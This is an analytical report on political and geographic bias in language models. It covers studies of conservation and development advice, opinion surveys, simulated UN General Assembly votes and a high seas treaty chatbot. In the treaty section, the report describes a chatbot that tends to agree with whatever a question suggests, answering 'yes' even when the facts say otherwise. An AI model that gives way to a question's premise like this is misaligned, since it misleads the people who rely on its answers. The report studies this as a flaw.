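It is also unclear whether these omissions favour developed countries. European academics wrote much of the literature that questions economic growth, while many governments of developing countries want faster growth. A chatbot that ignores this literature leaves out a radical view that most developing countries do not hold. The neglect of Indigenous knowledge is more relevant to the high seas treaty, which refers to the traditional knowledge of Indigenous peoples and local communities. But the Indigenous peoples of Canada and Australia live in developed countries, so this omission does not clearly favour developed countries either.

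Training data is only one possible cause. Much Indigenous knowledge is oral, and some communities choose not to publish theirs, so even a corpus of everything published would contain relatively little of it. Post-training could explain the modest solutions, if developers rewarded cautious answers on political subjects. The wording of the questions probably contributed too, because a general question about fisheries decline does not mention a community whose methods the answer might describe.

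The study also did not compare the chatbots' answers with other texts. If UN reports on fisheries rarely use the phrase "environmental justice" either, the chatbots may have reproduced the style of official documents. The team could test this by applying the same coding and word counts to UN assessments of the nine problems.

### Whose expertise on ecological restoration

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, led by Danilo Urzedo, wrote 30 questions about experts, organisations and techniques for restoring damaged ecosystems, and asked ChatGPT each one 1,000 times. The study appeared in *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications* in 2024, and CSIRO describes it in *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*.

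More than two-thirds of the answers relied on the expertise of male academics at universities in the United States. The answers drew on restoration in 145 countries, but only 7% of the evidence came from low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where nearly half of the world's people live. Indigenous and community projects accounted for 2%. The regions with the largest gaps in coverage included Polynesia, Melanesia, South Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa.

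More than half of the 265 organisations ChatGPT named were non-profits, especially large international ones such as the Worldwide Fund for Nature (9.8%) and The Nature Conservancy (7.9%). Trees accounted for almost 92% of the plants mentioned, and the answers contained little about grasslands, savannahs and coastal habitats. This could lead to bad advice, because planting trees in ecosystems that are not forests can degrade the soil and use up scarce water. Urzedo notes that developing countries have made most of the official pledges to restore land, so the officials most likely to need such advice work in places the answers seldom covered.

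These figures describe the experts and places that ChatGPT named, which may not be the sources it learned from. Moayeri and colleagues found 650 answers in which a model mentioned the World Bank, often as its source, and those answers were no more accurate than the rest. An American professor's name in an answer is similarly weak evidence that the advice came from that professor's work.

Asking ChatGPT each of the 30 questions 1,000 times shows precisely how it usually answers them, but not how it would answer other questions. If the team had asked who restores mangroves in Senegal, the answers might have included Senegalese experts.

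The published research on restoration may be as one-sided as the answers. Urzedo points out that high-income countries have large open databases that technology companies collect data from. If 7% of published restoration studies came from poorer countries, ChatGPT would have reflected the literature accurately, and adding more of the same literature to its training data would not help. If the figure were 25%, the model or its training data would have made the imbalance worse. CSIRO's account does not compare ChatGPT's answers with the published research.

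### African scholarship on development

McKenna and Tshuma argue in *Insidious by Design* (2026) that students who ask a model how African countries can develop will probably see the World Bank's view before Walter Rodney's. Rodney, a Guyanese historian, argued in 1972 that colonial powers had caused Africa's poverty by extracting its wealth. On this view, underdevelopment is a product of history rather than an early stage that every country passes through.

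The evidence is only 16 answers, which McKenna and Tshuma collected from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot between September 2025 and February 2026, mostly using free versions. They asked each chatbot how the developed and underdeveloped worlds differ, how African countries can achieve development, what developing countries need, and how aid organisations should work in Africa. The rest of the study, 96 short stories about characters with different South African names, concerns race and gender.

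The answers followed mainstream development economics, with lists that included governance, infrastructure and education. Several began with a warning that terms such as "underdeveloped" are problematic but then used them. None mentioned Rodney's theory or cited the Egyptian-French economist Samir Amin. One answer, from Claude, mentioned *Dead Aid*, the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo's critique of foreign aid, but only as an example of the debate about whether aid works.

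McKenna and Tshuma observed these absences, but they call their findings suggestive, not definitive. Sixteen answers are too few to estimate how often Rodney would appear. If each answer had a 15% chance of mentioning Rodney, there would still be a 7% chance that none of the 16 did. The claim that the World Bank's framework is more likely to appear fits the answers well, at least for these four questions, though it rests on the researchers' judgment that the lists resembled the Bank's approach. They also do not report how many Western economists the answers named. If the chatbots named hardly any economists, Rodney's absence would be weaker evidence about how they treat African scholarship in particular.

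They argue, without having examined a corpus, that African scholarship is too rare in the training data to appear in answers. They also acknowledge that models can write about African thinkers when asked, which suggests that the models learned at least some of this scholarship but do not use it by default. Scarcity of published work is an unlikely cause in Rodney's case, since his 1972 book is famous and widely cited.

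The wording of the questions probably had some effect, since "What do developing countries need?" calls for a list of needs rather than a history of colonialism. One of the study's stories shows how much context can change an answer. When ChatGPT was given only McKenna's name, it wrote about a woman in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna was logged in, it wrote about a researcher in Makhanda, the South African town where McKenna works.

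A follow-up study could test whether the models never learned African scholars' explanations or learned them but leave them out by default. Researchers would ask the same four questions many times, then repeat them with a request to include those explanations. If the new answers described Rodney's and Amin's arguments accurately, the models must have learned them. Vague or wrong answers would make a lack of training text a more plausible cause.

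A model that leaves out Rodney neglects an important school of African thought, but its answers could still come close to what African states have officially said they want. The African Union's development plan, Agenda 2063, calls for good governance, infrastructure and industrialisation, much like the lists that McKenna and Tshuma criticise.

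## Whose positions do models take on international policy?

In opinion surveys, language models have tended to answer like people in wealthy Western countries. But when asked to vote on UN resolutions, most models voted more like developing countries than like the United States. Neither kind of test shows whether a model can explain what a developing country wants from a negotiation, which is what a delegate usually needs to know.

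### Opinion surveys

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model built by Anthropic, where they worked, 2,556 multiple-choice questions from two international surveys. They compared the probability the model gave each option with the share of people in each country who chose it. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

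The model's answers could differ widely even from those of the country they matched most closely. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it, so Americans' answers were much closer to Turks' than to the model's.

Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers toward opinion in that country, but sometimes much too far. When the question mentioned Russia, the model's probability of calling sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable rose from 0.8% to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians gave that answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the answers closer to opinion in the countries where those languages are mainly spoken.

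Durmus and colleagues thought the lean probably came from the mostly English training text and the mostly North American people who rated the model's replies. They found that the amount of training on those ratings had little effect on whose opinions the model resembled, which is weak evidence that the lean came from pretraining.

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, with national survey data. EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map* plots the models and 107 countries and territories on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from survival to self-expression. All five models were near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as a person from a given country brought their answers closer to the survey data for 71–81%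 of countries.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, and nobody seems to have repeated either comparison in full on the leading models of late 2026. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* comes closest and reports similar results, but these may be due largely to its short English survey. Many of the questions in these surveys also concern family, religion and personal morality, so the answers are weak evidence of how a model would treat a dispute between governments.

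### Votes on General Assembly resolutions

Chupilkin (2026), in *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek each vote once on 5,555 resolutions that the UN General Assembly adopted between 1946 and 2025 in recorded, non-unanimous votes. The models received the full text of each resolution. The prompt told them to judge the text only on its substance, not to assume that they represented any country, and to reply with one word: support, abstain or oppose.

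GPT-5 supported 97.3% of the resolutions, Gemini 88.5% and Claude 77.8%. Claude abstained on most of the others. DeepSeek supported 37.8% and opposed 44.8%. High support is normal among developing countries, such as Mexico (92.6%), Indonesia (91.4%) and India (82.6%).

Chupilkin compared the models with countries in two ways. The simpler measure counts opposition as −1, abstention as 0 and support as 1. If *m* is the model's vote on a resolution, *c* is the country's vote, and *N* is the number of resolutions on which both voted, the similarity score is

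*S* = 1 − Σ(*m* − *c*)² / 4*N*

Suppose a model supports three resolutions, while a country supports one, abstains on another and opposes the third. The differences are 0, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 5. Dividing by 4 × 3 gives 5/12, and subtracting that from 1 gives a score of about 0.58. Identical votes would score 1, and opposite votes on every resolution would score 0.

By this measure, GPT-5 was closest to Timor-Leste, followed by Seychelles and Cabo Verde. Claude and Gemini were also closest to Timor-Leste, followed by Kiribati and Tuvalu. DeepSeek was closest to South Sudan, Palau and Micronesia, but its scores were much lower.

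The main measure, the ideal point, is a voter's estimated position on a line that has the United States toward one end. A program estimates these positions from the models' votes and 841,403 votes by countries. It also estimates how well each resolution separates voters along the line, so a resolution that divides countries in the usual way has much more influence than one that almost everyone supports. Each voter gets a position for every annual session, and the method assumes that voters move gradually. Resolutions that recur every year keep the scale comparable over time.

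The table gives the models' average distances from the nearest permanent member of the Security Council and from the United States in 2001–2025. A distance of 1 is one standard deviation of all the positions. The last column gives the country with the highest similarity score over all years.

| Model | Nearest permanent member | Distance from the United States | Most similar country by raw votes |
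|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Russia (0.248) | 2.411 | Timor-Leste (0.982) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Russia (0.144) | 2.269 | Timor-Leste (0.949) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Russia (0.182) | 2.005 | Timor-Leste (0.938) |
| DeepSeek | France (0.408) | 1.459 | South Sudan (0.737) |

All four models were farther from the United States than from any other permanent member. When Chupilkin repeated the analysis with an earlier study's country data, which end in 2012, each model had the same nearest member as before.

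This line combines every subject the Assembly votes on, so a model can be close to Russia on it without agreeing with Russia about Ukraine. The two measures also give different results in places. By raw votes since 2001, GPT-5, Claude and Gemini were closer to China than to Russia, and the country DeepSeek least resembled was China, not the United States.

### How much of this is a habit of saying yes?

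Every resolution in the study had already won a majority, so the answers of a model that tends to agree with official texts will resemble the votes of countries that are usually in the majority. A program that printed "support" every time would score at least 0.926 with Mexico, because Mexico supported 92.6% of the resolutions. GPT-5 came close to doing this, so its match with Timor-Leste shows little more than that both supported nearly every resolution.

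Chupilkin also looked at 2,104 resolutions that the United States opposed while China and Russia (or the Soviet Union) supported them. GPT-5 supported 96.1% of these, which seems like a strong rejection of American positions. Each model's support rate for the other 3,451 resolutions can be calculated from the total support rates.

| Model | Support when the US opposed and China and Russia supported | Support for all other resolutions |
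|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.4% | 91.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.2% | 85.5% |
| DeepSeek | 36.1% | 38.9% |

Every model was less likely to support resolutions that the United States opposed. The difference was largest for Claude, which abstained on 637 of the 2,104. The other resolutions were probably less controversial, so this doesn't show that the models lean toward the United States. But it does suggest that the 96.1% mostly reflects GPT-5's tendency to support almost any resolution. DeepSeek's support hardly changed between the two groups, so its votes seem to have had little to do with the division between the United States on one side and China and Russia on the other.

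The ideal-point method does not solve this problem. It accounts for some resolutions attracting more support than others, but not for a voter's general tendency to vote yes. The United States is often in the minority on adopted resolutions, so a voter who supported all of them would probably end up far from it, whatever that voter's views. Adding an imaginary voter who always votes yes would show how much of GPT-5's distance from the United States comes from a tendency to vote yes. Chupilkin acknowledges that adopted resolutions favour support but does not report such a check.

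The prompt may also have encouraged agreement. It included each text's UN document symbol, and the symbols of adopted resolutions normally begin with "A/RES". The models could probably infer from this that the Assembly had approved the text, and they may have memorized how countries voted. A harder test would use rejected drafts, or resolutions rewritten to mean the opposite.

A tendency to say yes can't fully explain the models' positions, though. Claude declined to support more than 1,200 resolutions, and its position was still about two standard deviations from that of the United States.

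A model that disagrees with the United States does not necessarily disagree with developed countries in general. In 2024, 172 countries voted for a resolution on Palestinian self-determination and seven voted against. All four models supported it, but so did much of the developed world, including many European countries. The models' support for a resolution on rural poverty from the same month is better evidence of disagreement with developed countries, which cast most of the 52 votes against it. That resolution passed with 129 votes in favor.

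These are two of five examples Chupilkin chose to illustrate the disagreement with the United States. The study does not report how the models voted on all the resolutions that divided developed from developing countries. But it places GPT-5, Claude and Gemini closer to Russia and China than to Britain and France, so these models also differ from developed countries other than the United States.

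### Supporting a text and knowing a position

In 2020 the Assembly voted 187 to 2 for a resolution on the right to food, with the United States opposed. The text calls hunger "an outrage and a violation of human dignity" and also covers trade, finance and the transfer of technology to poorer countries. All four models supported the resolution. A one-word vote can't show whether a model agreed with the demands about technology or only with the statement about hunger.

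The vote also required no knowledge of what developing countries want, because the resolution stated it. When a delegate asks how to divide the gains from marine genetic resources, the model has no such text, so it has to recall that some governments want compulsory payments and include this in its answer. Chatbots that left environmental justice out of their advice on fisheries might well have voted for a resolution about it.

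Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science*, tested models' knowledge of countries' positions more directly, using draft Security Council resolutions. In one task, a model had to pick a draft's co-sponsor from five countries. GPT-4o was right 46% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. Its answers therefore reflected some knowledge of diplomatic partnerships, but not enough for a delegate to rely on.

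In another task, models voted as the representative of a named country. About 98% of the real votes were in favour and only 16 of some 17,400 were against, so a model could match most of them without knowing anything about the country.

### A second study of UN votes

*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mao and Cambria, 2025) compared four models with UN General Assembly delegates, using 5,602 votes from 1946 to 2012. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

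Of the four models, only Gemini disagreed with the United States, which ranked 181st out of 200 delegations in agreement with Gemini. The other three agreed slightly with the United States and disagreed with China, GPT-4o mini most strongly. All four agreed relatively closely with delegates from Latin America and from western and central Africa.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and this accounts for some of the difference from Chupilkin's results. Suppose a model and a country each support 90% of resolutions and oppose the rest. Even if their votes were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa would then be zero, while the similarity score would be 0.82. A model that supports nearly everything therefore gets little credit for matching a country that does the same.

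The prompts also differed. Zhang and colleagues gave the models a short description of each resolution instead of the full text, and told them to act as the representative of "a country" without naming one. A model answering as an American delegate would vote differently from one answering as a Brazilian. The short descriptions also contained less of the humanitarian language that might lead a model to vote yes.

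Despite these differences, the studies agree about the models they share. Gemini 2.5 Flash was far from the United States in both. DeepSeek disagreed with China in Zhang and colleagues' study and had its lowest recent similarity score with China in Chupilkin's, although the two may have used different versions. The clearest conflict is between the results for GPT-4o mini and GPT-5. GPT-5 is a much larger and newer model, so its training could explain the difference as easily as the prompt or the measure. Running GPT-5 with Zhang and colleagues' prompt would help separate these explanations.

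### Choosing between people from rich and poor countries

Some models favour people from poorer countries when they have to choose between two individuals. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told five models to act as a professor who could share a paywalled article, an unpublished dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from a country in the Global North and the other from one in the Global South. The requests were otherwise identical. The researchers also reversed the order of the two people to see whether it affected the choice, for a total of 307,200 prompts.

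They then estimated what each model would do if the two countries had the same GDP per person.

| Model | Chose the person from the Global South | Estimate for countries with equal incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.5% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 74.8% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 11–13% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 14.9% | 11–13% |

The three large models seem to have responded mainly to poverty. They chose people from Ethiopia, Rwanda and Uganda almost every time, but chose people from Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which the study also classes as Global South, much less often. When incomes were equal, Claude had no clear preference between the Global North and the Global South, and GPT-4o leaned toward the Global North.

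Llama and Gemma, two small models that can run on a laptop, favoured the Global North whatever the countries' incomes. They were also much more sensitive to the order of the names. Llama chose the person from the Global North 95% of the time when that person came first, and 45% of the time when that person came second. AlDahoul and colleagues suggest that the small models' preference could come from weaker post-training or from the geographic skew of their pretraining data. They could not separate these causes, because the models differ in size, developer and training.

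The preferences may rarely matter in practice. In a pilot where each model received one request at a time, the models approved every request, regardless of country. Claude also refused to choose in 3.3% of the main study's prompts, typically explaining that choosing by nationality would be discriminatory. Helping a researcher from a poor country is also different from supporting that country's government in a negotiation. A model could share an article with a Senegalese student and still advise against compulsory benefit-sharing.

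### Where the developer is based

Chupilkin found that a developer's home country did not predict its model's votes well. The connection between home country and a model's answers has been stronger in tests about political leaders or conflicts between countries.

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* reports a test of 19 models on 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, the official languages of the UN. The researchers first asked each model to describe a person, without mentioning politics. They then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably it portrayed the person. This method is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire is.

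Models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, Russian, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

The language of the prompt also affected the answers. Across all the models, prompts in Chinese produced more favourable descriptions of people who supported China, and prompts in Russian did the same for people who supported Russia or the Soviet Union. Answers in English, French and Spanish were similar to one another. All three are official languages in both developed and developing countries, so the similarity isn't evidence of which group's views the answers reflect.

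The study did not investigate the causes, and models from the same country also differed. For example, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people with progressive views. The study also provides little evidence about developed and developing countries as groups, since none of the 19 models came from Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The political figures were disproportionately Western, with few from Africa.

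In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) tried to find when in training such preferences appear. They compared seven small models, each from a different company, before and after post-training. Each model read about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles so that neither was always the aggressor.

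Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training and favoured it by odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. The three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved toward it, although only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. The pattern across companies could be chance, but Qwen's change is too large for that. If each model had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eight.

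Bladon and Bent conclude that these preferences come from post-training. If so, a skewed pretraining corpus would matter less than the argument about developed countries implies. But pretrained models answer questions poorly, so the researchers say they cannot rule out that these models had learned preferences the test failed to bring out. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state media showed that pretraining text can change a model's stance, so either stage can probably make a model favor a country.

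Telling a model to be neutral only partly reduces its bias. When Bladon and Bent told Qwen to answer as neutrally as possible, its preference for China fell by roughly half. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, likewise found that simple instructions of this kind had a limited effect on which country's account of a disputed historical event a model favoured.

Sympathy for a government and agreement with its policies need separate tests, because a model that praises a government may not vote as that government does. In Waight and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 nearly always gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o. Yet in both studies of UN votes, a DeepSeek model voted quite differently from China. The prompts differed across these studies, and the DeepSeek models may not have been the same version.

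### Why the tests point in different directions

The survey results compare models with the public, while the voting results compare them with governments, so the two contradict each other less than they appear to. Many Americans would presumably agree that everyone has a right to food, although their government voted against the resolution. A model with the liberal values common among people in wealthy Western countries might therefore support most of what the General Assembly adopts, and might also give a scarce item to the person from the poorer country.

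If this explanation is right, models would lean toward wealthy countries on questions of personal values and away from those countries' governments when a prompt describes poverty or states a humanitarian aim. This fits GPT-5, Claude and Gemini fairly well, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek opposed nearly half of the resolutions or why Llama and Gemma preferred people from wealthy countries.

Training data could support either result, since text from developed countries often criticises those countries' governments, and UN documents express principles that developing countries helped to write. Chupilkin suggests that such principles may be common in pretraining text, that post-training may reward kind answers, or that models may tend not to reject official language. The study's results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

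A better test could use Olmo 3, the open model that Ceron and colleagues examined at every stage of its training. Researchers could have each version vote on the same resolutions and see when support for developing countries' positions appeared. If the version with only pretraining already voted like Timor-Leste, then training on text written largely in wealthy countries would have produced a model that votes against those countries' governments.

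## What did the high seas treaty chatbot get wrong, and why?

Ziegler and colleagues published 15 questions they had put to their high seas treaty chatbot and used six of the answers to illustrate bias. In the most serious case, the chatbot presented official praise for the treaty as the view of developing countries. But the examples don't show that the language model's training data caused these problems, and another of the chatbot's mistakes favored developing countries. The documents the chatbot searched, the wording of the questions and a tendency to answer "yes" could explain much of what went wrong.

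### The treaty

The BBNJ Agreement concerns marine life in the roughly two-thirds of the ocean that lies outside any country's jurisdiction. Governments negotiated it for almost two decades and adopted it in June 2023. Mukherjee and McCook (2026), in *Marine Biological Diversity of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction (BBNJ)*, describe its four main parts:

- marine genetic resources and the sharing of benefits from them
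- area-based management tools, such as marine protected areas
- environmental impact assessments
- capacity-building and the transfer of marine technology to developing countries

Benefit-sharing was one of the main controversies. Many developing countries argued that genetic resources from the high seas are the common heritage of humankind, a principle that the Law of the Sea Convention applies to minerals on the international seabed. On this view, companies that profit from these resources should have to share the money. Many developed countries instead invoked the freedom of the high seas, under which whoever collects a sample may use it.

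The final text includes both principles. It requires countries to share money as well as knowledge, but the countries that have joined must still decide together how much users pay and in what form. Until they do, each developed country in the treaty pays into a special fund every year, giving half as much as it contributes to the treaty's own budget.

The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026. It reached 100 parties on 23 September, after Germany, Canada, Australia and three other countries ratified it that week (High Seas Alliance, *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties*, 2026). Nigeria joined in November (allAfrica, *Nigeria Submits BBJN Treaty Ratification Instrument to UN*, 2026). The parties will hold their first conference in January 2027. The United States, Russia and India were still outside the treaty in June 2026. Mukherjee and McCook point out that ships under those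 countries' flags would not have to share benefits.

### How the chatbot worked

According to the University of Rhode Island, the team built the chatbot in 2023 after colleagues who worked with people in the negotiations asked whether ChatGPT was safe to use. It used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so its answers about the final treaty had to come from the documents it received with each question or from guesswork.

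These documents came from the fifth and last negotiating session. They included the final treaty, earlier drafts, the results of small-group work, and delegations' proposals and statements. The team added reports from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which summarises UN environmental talks for outsiders.

Software split the documents into passages of about a paragraph and converted each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It did the same with the user's question, then ranked the passages by how closely their vectors pointed in the same direction as the question's:

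similarity = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Here *q* is the vector for the question and *p* the vector for a passage. A score near 1 means the two are close in meaning. The software copied the highest-ranked passages into the prompt until they filled 3,000 tokens, or about 2,250 words. GPT-3.5 could process only 4,097 tokens at a time, which left about 1,100 for the instructions, the question and the answer.

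This method finds passages that resemble the question, regardless of who wrote them. It can also fill the prompt with near-duplicates, because the database held several drafts of the same articles. As an invented example, suppose the prompt has room for 20 passages, and 25 versions of the benefit-sharing articles score above 0.88 for similarity. If a Pacific island's complaint that the payments are too small scores 0.86, GPT-3.5 never receives it, even though it is in the database.

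The prompt described GPT-3.5 as a "helpful policy analyst" and included instructions to answer from the passages. The prompt also had the treaty's name wrong, with "National Borders" in place of "National Jurisdiction", though this probably did little harm. The instruction to assume that questions referred to the final draft probably mattered more, because that draft contains what governments agreed to but not what they had wanted.

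The chatbot did best on questions that the text answers directly, and gave good summaries of how countries can create a marine protected area and what an environmental impact assessment involves. It also made mistakes that had no obvious connection with rich or poor countries. When asked how the treaty defines "cumulative impacts", it gave two competing definitions from an earlier draft. It also failed to report that the benefit-sharing committee has 15 members, although the number was in the passages it received.

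The table summarises the six answers that Ziegler and colleagues used to illustrate bias.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Suspected cause |
|---|---|---|
| Is equity a foundational concept for the treaty? | Yes, and it is a guiding principle in the preamble | Company websites in the training data |
| Has the treaty prioritised access and benefit-sharing? | Yes | Official documents that celebrate the treaty |
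| Has it done so from the perspective of developing countries? | Yes, particularly for developing countries | The same documents, which leave out grievances |
| What did Pacific island states suggest on benefit-sharing? | A list of requests | None (offered as a better answer) |
| The assessment process fails developing countries. What are its shortcomings? | It is not accurate to call it a failure | The hostile tone, or different search results |
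| What criticisms do developing countries have of the assessment process? | Several criticisms | The milder tone, or different search results |

### Equity in the preamble

Ziegler and colleagues call the first answer wrong because the word "equity" appears only once in the treaty, in Article 7, which sets out general principles. That count is correct, but the preamble uses "equitable" twice, referring to a "just and equitable international economic order" and to the "fair and equitable sharing of benefits" from digital sequence information (genetic data stored on computers). Article 7 does make equity a guiding principle, so the chatbot's factual error was naming the wrong part of the treaty.

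Whether equity is "foundational" to the treaty is a matter of judgment. A cautious lawyer might disagree with the chatbot that it is, but the answer was not absurd. *Intergenerational and Intra-generational Equity Under the BBNJ Agreement*, a legal study, finds a "profound commitment" to equity in the treaty's provisions. Mongabay's *ocean equity index aims to measure justice at sea* (2026) also reports that the treaty adopted the language of equity.

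The team suspected that GPT-3.5 was repeating praise of equity from company websites. They did not test this, and the documents in the database are a simpler explanation. When asked about digital sequence information, the chatbot closely followed the preamble's sentence on sharing the benefits of that information, so the software could clearly find that passage. The answer about equity also mentioned draft options for "fair and equitable benefit-sharing" and disagreements between developed and developing countries, which GPT-3.5 probably took from the documents too.

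The chatbot may also have tended to agree with whatever the question suggested. Six of the 15 published questions call for a yes or no, and all six answers begin with "Yes". When asked whether the treaty applies to warships, the chatbot answered "Yes" and then correctly explained that it does not. Six selected examples are too few to estimate how often this happened, but the team could have checked by asking whether free trade is a foundational concept of the treaty. Another "yes" would have suggested a general tendency to agree, which would not require a separate explanation about equity.

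Even if company websites caused the error, it would be weak evidence of a bias toward developed countries. Exaggerating the treaty's commitment to equity could hide the treaty's shortcomings, but it could equally help a delegate from a developing country argue that richer countries owe more.

### Who thinks the treaty prioritised benefit-sharing?

The question about priorities has no single correct answer. One of the treaty's four main parts covers genetic resources and benefit-sharing, so "yes" is a reasonable answer based on the text. Ziegler and colleagues object that most negotiators from developing countries would say the treaty does not do enough. This is plausible, since many of those countries wanted a stronger commitment to common heritage, but the team did not quote any negotiators.

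The chatbot's answer is much harder to defend when the question asks for developing countries' perspective. It listed provisions on benefits, training and technology and concluded that the treaty had prioritised benefit-sharing, "particularly for developing countries". It left out those countries' objections and presented the treaty's own favourable wording as their view. A delegate who relied on this answer could badly misjudge the other side in a negotiation.

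The team blamed the documents, which celebrate the agreement and contain little about grievances. If they were right, any model that relied on those documents could have the same problem. But the documents may have contained objections that the search missed, or GPT-3.5 may have received objections and left them out. The team could have checked, because the chatbot's web page let users read the passages behind each answer, but the paper does not list them for these questions.

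Some of the team's criticism is inaccurate. The chatbot mentioned that the GEF had set aside money to help countries ratify the treaty. Ziegler and colleagues call the GEF the "Global Economic Fund", but it is the Global Environment Facility, and its trust fund is part of the treaty's financial mechanism. They also write that each country can get only one GEF grant, although many have received several. Their broader complaint, that the answer left out developing countries' objections to the conditions on GEF money, does not depend on these details.

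They considered the answer about Pacific island states an improvement because a more specific question had drawn out a less prominent viewpoint. However, it's unclear whether that viewpoint was the islands' own. The chatbot reported that the islands wanted simplified approval procedures and "enhanced readiness of support". It had used almost the same words to describe the treaty in its answer about developing countries' perspective. The islands may have proposed language that governments later adopted, or the chatbot may have attributed the treaty's language to them. Comparing the answer with the islands' written proposals would show which. The answer also barely mentions payments for genetic resources, which are central to the dispute over benefit-sharing.

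One mistake favoured developing countries. When asked whether marine genetic resources are the common heritage of mankind, the chatbot said yes. The treaty includes common heritage among its principles but does not apply that status to genetic resources, so the answer overstated what developing countries had won. Ziegler and colleagues classed it as a hallucination, not a bias. They suggest that the chatbot did not recognise "common heritage of mankind" as a legal term and matched it with similar words, such as "benefit of all humanity".

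ChatGPT's answer without the documents also shows little sign of favoring developed countries. The team asked it how countries would share the money from marine genetic resources. ChatGPT began its list of principles and methods with common heritage, and later suggested an international fund that would collect royalties or fees. It did not mention the freedom of the high seas, the principle that many developed countries preferred. This is only one answer, but it is the closest the study comes to showing what GPT-3.5 had learned about the benefit-sharing dispute from its training data.

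### A hostile question and a mild one

For the final pair of answers, the team told the chatbot that the treaty's environmental assessment process was "a failure of the UN to protect developing countries" and asked it to explain the shortcomings. The chatbot rejected the premise and listed provisions meant to help those countries. When the team instead asked what criticisms developing countries had, the chatbot described the burden on governments with few experts, the lack of attention to these countries' particular needs, and concerns about international interference in their decisions.

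Ziegler and colleagues call these "polar opposite" answers to substantially the same question, but the questions differ in more than tone. One asks the chatbot to accept an accusation, while the other asks it to report what governments think. Someone could deny that the process is a failure and still list the criticisms without contradiction. It would be fairer to ask for the same list politely and rudely, and give GPT-3.5 the same passages both times, so that any difference would come from the wording and not from the search.

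The answer to the milder question is also evidence against part of the team's explanation. If the documents hid developing countries' complaints, the chatbot should have found few or none. It found several, at least about environmental assessments, though one was out of date. The chatbot reported that some developing countries did not want a scientific body to decide whether an activity could go ahead. Under the final treaty, the country responsible for the activity makes that decision, so the objection applied to earlier drafts.

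These examples show that a chatbot can give one-sided answers about the treaty, but not how often this happens or why. The researchers were looking for answers that favoured developed countries. They chose the examples and judged the answers themselves, and no one scored the answers without knowing the study's aim. They printed one answer to each question. They also tried GPT-4 and reported that the biases persisted, but did not publish its answers. Only two of the 15 questions have an answer from ChatGPT without the documents, and neither is among the six in the table.

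The 2025 version of the paper includes questions about human rights abuses involving Thailand and the United States, according to the University of Rhode Island. Swapping the names of two countries in an otherwise identical question would be a better test than the pair of questions about environmental assessments. But the team could separate the effects of the training data from those of the documents only by asking each question both with and without the database.

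### Whose positions reach the UN record?

A chatbot that relies on UN documents can also reproduce an imbalance in them. Ziegler and colleagues argue that developed countries have more staff to write statements, articles and proposals. This argument is better supported than their explanation about company websites, because other researchers have observed the high seas negotiations directly.

*Pathways of scientific input into intergovernmental negotiations* (Tessnow-von Wysocki and Vadrot, 2024) is a study of how scientific information reached the negotiators. The research team took notes at the conference sessions between 2018 and 2023 and conducted 70 interviews, including 29 with government delegates. Nearly 200 delegations took part, but they varied greatly in size and expertise. One delegate said it was "very difficult, if not near impossible, to engage substantively across the text"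 without a very large delegation. Another said their country would bring more scientists if it had the money.

A small delegation might therefore speak about protected areas and leave another subject, such as benefit-sharing, to others. The documents would not show whether it was silent because it agreed, because it had no view or because its only specialist was in another meeting.

Some of the most important discussions also left little public record. The chatbot's documents came from the last two rounds of talks, in which small groups and the conference president held meetings that were closed to observers and not streamed online. The chatbot's database included the results of small-group work, but a list of agreed changes may not show who had asked for more and then conceded.

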